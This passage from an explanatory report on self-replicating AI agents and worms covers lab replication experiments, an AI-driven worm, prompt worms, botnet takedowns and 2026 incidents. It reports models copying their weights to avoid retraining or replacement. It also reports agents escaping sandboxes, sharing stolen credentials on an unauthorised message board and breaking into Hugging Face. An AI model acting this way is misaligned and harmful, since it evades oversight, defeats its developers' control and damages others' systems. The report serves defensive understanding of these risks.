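| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 0% | 0% |
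| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% | 15% |

Only the Qwen rows show self-replication. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of the Claude and GPT models on their own servers, so those agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results estimate what open-weight models might do once they are as capable as these models.

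Most of these models had more trouble finishing the copy than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but finished the copy in only 19%. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for their working text, rather than to a lack of skill. Better software for running the same model could fix both problems.

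The team then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from copies that earlier agents had installed, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second machine in 9% of the runs it did not refuse, and against a third in 6%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model copied itself to the other three in sequence, with each new copy making the next, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If its 33% success rate held at every machine, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but a typical attempt would end sooner.

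An outbreak can grow even at a low success rate if each infected machine infects more than one other on average. At a success rate of one in three, a copy that attacks one machine and then stops makes a third of a new copy on average, so the chain dies out, but a copy that can try four machines makes 1.3, and the chain grows. At a 6% success rate, it would need at least 17 targets. It would have time for that many, since an attempt takes about an hour and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, long enough for more than 200 attempts.

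The supply of targets is more likely to be the constraint. Each target must have a flaw the agent can exploit, a connection the agent can reach, disk space for the weights, and a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up 119 gigabytes (GB). Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this because the agent's instructions named the target.

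Each machine also had one easy flaw and lacked a firewall for web traffic, intrusion detection and a limit on repeated attempts. The website held the login details for the machine it ran on, which the paper concedes is rare in practice. Storing those details elsewhere, or accepting remote logins only from the administrators' network, would have stopped the copying at the first machine or at least forced the agent to find another way in.

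### A worm that works out its own attacks

The Palisade agents moved between similar servers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested a worm on a more varied network built to resemble a company's. Its 33 machines included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and the researchers gave them common, publicly known weaknesses. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, inside a sealed virtual network.

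The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. When it took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. It could also spread to machines too weak to run the model, where it installed a lighter copy of itself that sent queries to one of the GPU machines.

On average the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent in any run was seven generations. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. Divided by the 33 machines, it is 70%. The paper's figure for the share of machines the worm copied itself to, 61.8%, is correct. Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time, so gaining control was harder than copying, the reverse of the Qwen agents' results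 in the Palisade test.

Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week is an average of one doubling every 38 hours. The early growth may well have been faster, since a worm on a small network soon has few new targets left.

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. Guan and colleagues argue that this no longer works when the worm devises an attack for each machine. Their worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Defenders could have known about and fixed every weakness in the test, but a worm like this would require them to fix more weaknesses, and sooner.

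According to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*, the test network had no antivirus software, firewalls or software watching individual machines for suspicious behaviour. The lack of these defences makes 61.8% too high an estimate for a well-run company. The figure is also too low as an estimate of what a determined criminal could do, because the researchers chose not to give the worm any means of hiding.

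Segmentation would have hindered this worm, because a camera that cannot connect to the rest of the office cannot attack other machines there, and a light copy on that camera cannot reach the GPU machine that runs its model. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm cannot be stopped by removing any one machine, because any infected GPU machine can serve the others. In an office with hundreds of computers and two GPU servers, however, the worm depends on only two machines, and defenders know where they are. The hubs of an uneven network are worth protecting first for the same reason.

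### Small models on cheap devices

In an October 2026 Anthropic paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

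Their evidence comes from separate experiments, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes. In one, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types, from small hobbyist boards to servers. The Israeli news report *כמו וירוס* ("Like a Virus"), from ynet, says the success rate rose from 45% to more than 80% when earlier copies left notes for later attempts. A replicator could improve at a task this way without anyone retraining it.

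In another experiment, the researchers split Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Anthropic estimates that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours at that speed to set up a model on a new device, which implies 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work. For the smaller Qwen model, the estimate is 28 to 51 hours. Because setup would take this long, the doubling time would be days.

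The replication experiment used eight simulated Android devices on rented cloud servers. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, needs more than a terabyte of storage, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices instead of copying itself. It reached all eight devices in four out of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the experiment completed the replication sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The small models could query a larger one for help but did not use that help well.

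Every device in that trial had a maintenance connection that accepted commands without a password. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Switching the connection off or adding a password would have stopped the agent at the first device unless it found another way in. Blocking the devices' access to the server that ran GLM-5.2 would also have stopped the copies, because they could not continue without it.

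Tom's Hardware doubts that the effort would be worthwhile for an attacker. Anthropic calculated that a botnet as large as Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, could run about 133,000 shared copies of Gemma, with a combined output equal to that of only about 40 H100s, which are no longer the newest data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware also notes that infecting two million devices would take some 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. But that is the total work, which would be spread over a growing number of agents. If their number doubled every three days, they would reach two million devices in about nine weeks. The low output is the stronger objection, at least for an attacker who wants computing power. Knocking websites offline depends more on the devices' internet connections than on their processors.

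### Text that spreads from agent to agent

Prompt worms avoid the hardware problem because they use models that other people are already running. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, which both the Palisade and Toronto papers cite, demonstrated a text that spread between AI applications that look up stored documents before they answer, such as email assistants. This storage matters to defenders because an archived message can take effect again weeks later.

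The reproduction number of a prompt worm depends on how many agents receive its text and how many of them obey it. For illustration, if each infected agent sends the text to ten others a day and one in five of those passes it on, each infected agent adds two more per day. Real numbers would vary with the model and its permissions.

Suppose also that defenders reset a share s of all infected agents at the end of each day. The number of infected agents is then multiplied by (1 + 2)(1 − s) daily, so the worm dies out only if s is more than two-thirds. If each infected agent adds a new infections per cycle, the general condition is

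s > a / (1 + a)

Few organisations could find and reset two-thirds of their infected agents every day, but limiting messages would reduce the share they need to reset. If agents needed a person's approval to write to most recipients, so that the text reached one other agent a day instead of ten, *a* would fall from 2 to 0.2. Resetting just over a sixth of the infected agents each day would then be enough.

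A daily reset has to remove the text from the agent's memory and from every archive it reads, or the agent will soon pick up the text again. The companies that run the models are well placed to look for instructions that keep reappearing, since requests from many thousands of agents pass through their servers. Agents that reword the text as they pass it on would make that search harder.

### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

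In the Palisade and Toronto tests, people told the agents to spread. The tests therefore measured ability, and a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so unless told to. This matters a great deal when considering whether an agent might escape its operator's control without anyone intending it, but less for a criminal's worm, because the criminal supplies the instruction.

The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose. Other researchers have produced attempts by creating a reason for them. Air and colleagues summarise three such studies:

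- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.
- Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that a replacement was coming, and some sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

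The first finding is the hardest to interpret, because an agent running a cloud service might reasonably start more copies when traffic rises. Whether this is a warning sign depends on whether the agent had permission. The other two findings are more worrying because the copying would have protected the model from a decision by its developer. But both depended on a conflict the researchers had set up, and the low rate in Greenblatt's control condition suggests that the behaviour is rare without one.

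In a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, agents with conflicting tasks used self-replicating malware on each other. Such a conflict gives even an agent with no interest in its own survival a reason to spread a program. Air and colleagues think current systems may lack any lasting motive to replicate, but they expect training for longer and more independent work to make that motive more likely, because an agent cannot finish its task if someone shuts it down.

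Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 62% of runs against the first Palisade machine, none against the second and 78% against the third, though the wording of the task varied between runs. Every copy in a chain has to agree to the task, so a refusal rate of 78% would cut the reproduction number by 78%, which could be enough to stop a slow outbreak.

That protection disappears if someone retrains an open-weight model to comply. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI laboratories and governments, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that nobody yet has a robust way to build a safeguard against worm-like behaviour into such a model.

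### How AI replicators compare with classic worms

The clearest difference is speed. Spreading from one machine to 100,000 takes about 16.6 doublings. That is just under four hours at Code Red's doubling time of 14 minutes, and about 50 days at a doubling time of three days, which is a plausible reading of Anthropic's "days".

The second difference is size. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 4.5 GB. Sending it over a 20 Mbit/s connection takes half an hour.

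| | Code Red | Agent on GPU servers | Small model on cheap devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 14 minutes | 54 minutes, at the pace of the Palisade chain | 3 days |
| Time to reach 100,000 machines | About 4 hours | About 15 hours, if it never failed or ran out of targets | About 50 days |
| Size of one copy | About 4 kilobytes | Up to 119 GB in the Palisade tests | 4.5 GB |
| Time to send one copy at 20 Mbit/s | A few thousandths of a second | Up to 13 hours | Half an hour |

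The middle column shows that AI replicators are not always slow. Data centres have much faster connections than homes, and at 1,000 Mbit/s even 119 GB takes only 16 minutes to copy. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the Anthropic researchers say they are unsure whether replication could take the form of a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres, or one that cheats people out of money to pay for computing power. The 50-day figure applies only to the slow form on insecure devices.

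A slow replicator leaves time for people to act. A doubling time of three days corresponds to a contact rate of 0.23 per day. Defenders could stop that growth by cleaning each machine within about 4.3 days on average, compared with 20 minutes for Code Red. A security team could review each block by hand, and a manufacturer might have time to write and distribute a fix.

But the time is useful only if somebody notices the outbreak. With the ten-day detection time that Air and colleagues cite for companies, each infected machine would infect 2.3 others before it was removed, so the outbreak would grow. The owner of a TV box may never notice. There would be about ten infected machines worldwide after ten days and about a thousand after thirty, still so few that nobody might connect the cases. Code Red, by contrast, was impossible to overlook because it flooded networks within hours.

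The size of the model weights also gives defenders only limited help. A 4.5 GB transfer from an office printer to an unknown computer is easy to spot, and egress filtering can stop it, but a TV box receiving the same amount of data looks like it is streaming a film. Some of the Palisade agents downloaded the weights from a public model library instead of sending them from the infected machine, which would bypass a filter on outgoing traffic. The library's operator could see these downloads, but they could be hard to pick out among those of a popular model's many legitimate users.

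Light copies of the kind used in Toronto carry no weights, so limits on large transfers would not affect them. But they have to stay in contact with a machine that runs the model, and defenders can look for this traffic. Defenders can also look for the traffic of a model that runs across 15 boxes, because the boxes have to exchange data for every token. Tom's Hardware expects this to make such a network very easy to detect. That seems right if someone monitors the connections between the boxes, but the boxes may all be inside one home, where an internet provider cannot see that traffic.

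The third difference is that an agent that composes its own commands has no fixed signature. Air and colleagues also found that their agents moved the weights by several methods and arranged the files differently on each new machine, so a filter built from one infection might miss the next.

The weights, however, usually stay the same. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, points out in Engadget that malware can change both its signature and its behaviour, and argues that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. The Toronto worm varied its attacks with a fixed model, so his claim is too strong for behaviour, but it is closer to the truth for the weights file. Security software could look for known models on devices that would not normally run one, such as ovens, but finding one on a programmer's computer would not indicate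 an infection. A replicator could also avoid an exact match by changing a few of the weights or encrypting the file, without real retraining.

### How near the threat is

Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive but has two objections to Anthropic's evidence. The first is that the agent moved through a simulated network by a trivial route, so the experiment barely tested whether a model can break into real devices. Zhou and Freeman call their own evaluations simplified. Air and colleagues respond to a similar concern about their easy targets by saying that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that hacking ability is improving separately. That is a fair response, but the reproduction number depends on both steps, so it cannot be calculated while the break-in rate is unknown.

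Bailey also objects that the Anthropic experiment did not show full propagation. He thinks a real AI botnet would put a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere. Anthropic also notes that a replicator need not load a model onto every machine. The objection is correct about the eight-device trial, in which a large model installed a small one. It does not apply to the Palisade chain, where Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights and agent software three times and each copy attacked the next machine.

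He also expects AI to change who builds botnets more than what botnets can do. Mirai, a 2016 botnet that Bailey helped to analyse, already ran on many kinds of routers and cameras, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. If a model can do the adapting, attacks on rare devices become cheaper. Guan and colleagues reach a similar view, arguing that an attacker who runs the worm on stolen machines pays nothing for each further infection. On either account, the important defences are still familiar ones, such as patching, passwords and isolation, and neglecting them becomes riskier.

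Engadget also suggests that Anthropic may have published the research as marketing, since the company filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies worry about each other's recklessness. Anthropic's motive matters less because Palisade and the Toronto team had published stronger demonstrations months earlier, on more powerful hardware.

The sources disagree less about dates than headlines suggest. Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance in their simplified trial by the end of 2026, and that small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. Canal would have said the summer of 2027. Tom's Hardware says the threat does not currently apply, because the models that can finish the sequence are too large for cheap devices.

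The forecast extrapolates from small models' past improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that a small model with the same general score as GLM-5.2 will be as good at carrying out a long sequence of practical steps. That may be optimistic, since small models tend to lose track of long tasks, which is where the ones in Anthropic's trial failed.

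Other results suggest the opposite. In May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below Anthropic's size limit, already completed the Palisade sequence in a third of the runs it did not refuse. The Toronto worm also used a small model, and its designers credit much of its success to the software around the model, which supplied knowledge the model lacked. A forecast based on models alone could therefore give too late a date for an attacker who builds good software around one. Those tests had data-centre GPUs available, so they do not settle the question for TV boxes.

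A direct test of the forecast would be to repeat the eight-device trial with a new model of at most 30 billion parameters and no larger model directing it. If the model passed, the forecast would be met, but a 30-billion-parameter model would still be too large for the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment. It takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the boxes had 4 GB of memory each.

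## What real outbreaks, clean-ups and AI incidents show

Defenders have tried most of the available controls on real worms at least once. Port filters came too late to limit Slammer, and many owners had not installed the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. Police have remotely removed malware from the computers in large botnets, but some of the operators were back within a year. In the AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, agents broke into real systems, but nobody has reported that they copied themselves there.

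### Fast worms and late patches

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A complete copy fitted into one 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for the real Code Red outbreak. At that rate, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds (1/β), so a blacklist would have had to block each machine within that time to contain the worm.

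*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators were blocking its port within an hour, which was fast for people but far too late to limit the spread. Blocking did relieve networks of the worm's scanning traffic, which had already led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. It would have helped much less if Slammer had been written to destroy data.

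Conditions for filtering Slammer were also close to ideal, because existing equipment could recognise its packets and few essential services used the port. Moore and colleagues warn that filtering a port used for web pages could have done more harm than the worm. Slammer's own traffic, rather than filtering, slowed its spread. After about three minutes, the copies were sending 55 million probes a second and competing for the same bandwidth.

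Speed also makes less common software worth attacking. If 20,000 machines were vulnerable instead of 75,000, infections by a worm like Slammer would double about every 32 seconds, which is still too fast for anyone to intervene.

Slammer spread six months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, struck on May 12, 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* notes that many of the most destructive worms used flaws that owners had left open, sometimes for months after a patch came out.

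In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts. Only 34 of the 80 were infected. The other 46 lost services, in some cases because they had disconnected their systems as a precaution. The UK's National Audit Office found that all the infected health service organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and that properly managed firewalls would have protected even those that had not patched.

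WannaCry stopped spreading largely by accident. Each new copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it about seven hours into the outbreak for roughly ten dollars. He had meant to count infections using a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive traffic from infected machines.

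The stop mechanism did not recover files that the worm had already encrypted. It also failed on machines that could not reach the web directly, and some network operators disabled it by blocking the address as malicious. Altered versions without the check appeared within days. Defenders mostly depend on luck when the worm's author controls the stop mechanism and they do not know about it.

### A worm that repaired machines

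In August 2003 somebody released the Welchia worm to undo the damage of Blaster, a worm that had appeared a week earlier. Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, fetched Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

Welchia's search for new machines flooded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, among others, and in September the State Department lost its system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Welchia also could not tell an office PC from a cash machine, and it restarted computers without their owners' knowledge, which is risky in itself.

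A repair worm has to search for vulnerable machines as aggressively as the worm it is meant to stop, or it will reach them too late, so it produces much the same traffic. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, suggests in the Formosa Deportiva article that AI worms could serve benevolent purposes. An AI worm might choose its targets more carefully than Welchia did, but it would still need to enter machines without their owners' consent, and any mistake in it would spread with it.

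### Conficker and the registration of domain names in advance

Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and infected several million computers. Each day, every copy calculated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The operator needed to register only one of the names. But the list depended only on the date, so anyone who had reverse-engineered the worm could calculate it in advance.

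Security companies, researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the domain names Conficker generated before its operator could use them. The group pointed many of the names to sinkholes. In March 2009 the operator released a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, spread over more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .pl or .cl), up from at most eight. The group had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to cooperate. Most did, though many had never dealt with the group before.

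The larger list was harder to block, but each missed name mattered less. In the older versions, every infected machine tried all 250 names, so the operator could have reached every machine through a single missed name. In the new version, each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a missed name would have let the operator reach about 1% of the machines that day. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and in April 2009 the operator used this to distribute spam software and a fake antivirus program.

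The working group concluded in its review that it had largely kept the operator from controlling the botnet but had failed to get the machines cleaned. A sinkhole receives messages from infected machines but does not remove the infection, and the early versions of Conficker needed no instructions to keep spreading. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology examined the sinkhole records six years later and found nearly a million machines still infected. Countries that had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers did no better than the others. Differences in technical development and in the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries.

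### Devices that nobody patches

Mirai began spreading in August 2016 through cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords, which it guessed from a list of about 60 common username and password combinations. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) found that the number of infections at first doubled about every 75 minutes, reached some 65,000 in 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000 in November.

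Mirai existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But restarting didn't change the password, so Mirai could infect the device again within minutes.

People remember Mirai for an attack aimed at Sony's PlayStation Network. According to Engadget, the attack also overwhelmed Dyn, which translated web addresses for much of the internet, and cut many users off from Amazon, GitHub, PayPal and Twitter. Bailey says specialists had not thought the kinds of devices Mirai infected were useful to an attacker.

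Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had published the code in 2016, and others were already running their own versions. One version disrupted the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in November 2016. The company filtered the traffic in its network and issued a software update that customers received by restarting their routers. Most were back online within a few days. A provider can repair routers it supplies in this way, but nobody can do the same for an unbranded camera whose maker has no update service.

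Prosecution and filtering have not ended Mirai. In July 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Mirai variants were reaching devices through NetNut, a residential proxy network. Such networks sell access to other people's home connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household.

Kimwolf, the botnet on which Anthropic based its estimates, consisted of two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). Many of those boxes sat behind home routers that should have shielded them from the internet, but Kimwolf's operators reached them from inside the home, through devices that already belonged to a proxy network. A rule that kept devices off the open internet would not have been enough to protect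 them.

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against Kimwolf and three other botnets. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) counts more than three million devices across the four botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes attacks of about 30 terabits per second. A court had authorised the US part of the operation, which targeted the servers that controlled the botnets. Seizing these servers stops the attacks for a while, but the devices remain as vulnerable as before.

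The proxy networks are large targets themselves. Jacobs reports in *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet* that NetNut, which researchers also call Popa, had more than two million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes. The FBI seized hundreds of domains, and Google closed the accounts that controlled the network and updated Android's built-in malware scanner to flag the apps involved. Google said this reduced the pool of devices by millions. But many off-brand boxes do not have that scanner, so some of the reduction must come from cutting devices off from their controllers, which an operator can replace.

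Dutch police carried out a bigger operation against Asocks, another proxy service, in May 2026. Asocks used at least 17 million devices in 163 countries. All 200 of its control servers were at one hosting provider, which voluntarily took them offline once it learned what they were for. Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026) points out that the malware is still on every device and will accept a new controller.

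NetNut's and Asocks's software came inside cheap devices and ordinary-looking apps and did not need to copy itself, so controls on self-replication would have missed both. But they give a worm a ready-made way into millions of homes.

### Taking botnets away from their operators

Clean-ups differ in what they do to the infected machine. Some only cut its link to the operator, while others also delete the malware.

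| Botnet and date | Step that worked | Machines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, June 2014 | False entries in the machines' lists of one another, and seizure of the fallback domains | 500,000 to 1 million cut off; infections down 31% after six weeks | A small successor appeared in July 2014 |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police took over the control servers and sent a removal file through them | More than 1.6 million infected in the preceding ten months; the file cleaned those still connected in April | Returned in November 2021; about 130,000 machines by March 2022 |
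| Qakbot, August 2023 | The FBI redirected the traffic to its own servers and sent an uninstaller | More than 700,000 identified | Small campaigns with a new version from December 2023 |
| PlugX (a variant that spread by USB drive), ended January 2025 | The FBI and French partners sent the malware's own delete command from a captured server | About 4,258 cleaned in the United States | Infected USB drives could still reinfect cleaned computers |
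| Sality, August 2026 | Sinkholing of the links between machines, and seizure of domains | More than 15,000 isolated | The malware stays until owners remove it |

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no central server. Each infected machine kept a list of others and passed commands along. Researchers had attacked the network before, and its operators had repaired it. In 2014 the defenders filled the machines' lists with addresses of computers they controlled, until the machines communicated only with those computers. As a fallback, the malware generated a thousand new domain names every week, through which the operators could have reconnected, so the defenders blocked those names at the same time.

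The same approach worked in 2026 on Glassworm, which spread among software developers through shared code. It had four separate control channels, including one on a public blockchain whose records nobody can delete. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* mentions earlier reports that Glassworm's infrastructure could not be taken down. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how the security company, with Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, disrupted all four channels on May 26 at 14:00 UTC.

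Anthropic and the Toronto team stress that AI worms lack a single off switch. GameOver Zeus and Glassworm show that a network without one can still be stopped as long as its machines take instructions from somewhere, because defenders can disrupt those instructions. This approach does not work against a replicator that needs no instructions.

Sality comes closest to that case. It has circulated since 2003 by attaching itself to program files, and infections kept renewing themselves without the operator's help, as CrowdStrike explains in TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*. The operation of August 31, 2026, cut the infected machines off from the operator, who can no longer send them new malware, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure*. It did not stop infected files from infecting others. Shadowserver now passes the addresses of infected machines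 to internet providers and national agencies, so the clean-up depends on the machines' owners, and Conficker's history gives little reason to expect them to act quickly.

The clean-ups of Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX went further, because investigators could remove each malware through the channel it used to receive instructions. This avoids Welchia's main fault, which was searching the internet for machines, because the removal file goes only to infected machines that request instructions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports actions in seven countries and more than 700,000 infected computers.

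The PlugX variant was a true self-replicating program. It kept copying itself to USB drives, and from there to other computers, after its operators had abandoned it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address of its old control server for $7 and recorded connections from around 100,000 infected addresses every day. US courts then authorised the FBI to send infected machines in the United States a command to delete the program. The command did not reach USB drives that were unplugged at the time.

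Deleting malware does not block the route it used to get in or stop the people behind it. Ten months after Emotet's removal, its operators rebuilt their network by having another botnet, TrickBot, install new copies. The removal only delayed them, but ten months without one of the main delivery services for ransomware was a real gain. Later operations have used the same method. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 US authorities removed Gootloader, malware linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers and seized the domains that distributed it.

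### AI agents on real systems in 2026

The most serious AI incident so far began inside OpenAI, which was training and testing models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. The sandboxes could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in the service to get out. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

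OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to May 12, when an agent left a note on the package service asking others for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work alone began using the service as an unauthorised message board to share methods and stolen credentials. An internal team saw some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff on call decided that the test could continue.

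In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. By July 8, the date the timeline gives for the end of the rebuild, agents had regained internet access and made a new board. Like restarting a camera infected with Mirai, rebuilding the service removed what had accumulated but left a way for it to return.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own models. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the activity within days. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it still did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, and the company connected the intrusion to its models the next day, ten weeks after the first note. By then the agents had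 run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, as Axios reports.

Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them to analyse the attack, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that also directed Anthropic's eight-device experiment, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Restrictions on capable open-weight models would therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

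OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models had been told they had no access, but no technical barrier kept them offline. Anthropic found all three cases on July 24, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

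In one of these cases, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the library's automatic checks removed it. This was the closest of the three cases to an outbreak. But all 15 systems got the package directly from the library, and Anthropic doesn't mention it spreading from them to others. The library could also stop distributing the package by deleting one file.

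On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In all these tests the developers had switched off safeguards that their public products have, so the incidents are better evidence about containment in laboratories than about how models on sale behave.

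The other evidence comes from criminals. In the summer of 2026, Symantec's researchers set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the instructions of an agent that tried to use it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent searches for exposed AI services and uses their models to plan its actions, at the owner's expense. Its operators designed it to carry out up to 100,000 actions without approval, including breaking into other systems, installing software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfecting machines that had been cleaned. The boundary that failed was basic access control, since the services it looks for accept requests from anyone. Symantec noticed the agent only because of the decoy, and it is unknown how long the agent had been operating. Its success rate is also unknown, because the decoy did not run its tools.

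Google found a more advanced operation through a server that the attackers had left exposed. Without human involvement, their system examined newly published patches for web applications, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes it as the first such case Google has seen. Like WannaCry, the operation exploited the delay between a patch's release and its installation, but automation can cut the time attackers need to prepare from weeks to very little. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, observes in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that a patch is public at once but protects only those who have installed it.

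### Whether any of these agents sustained its own spread

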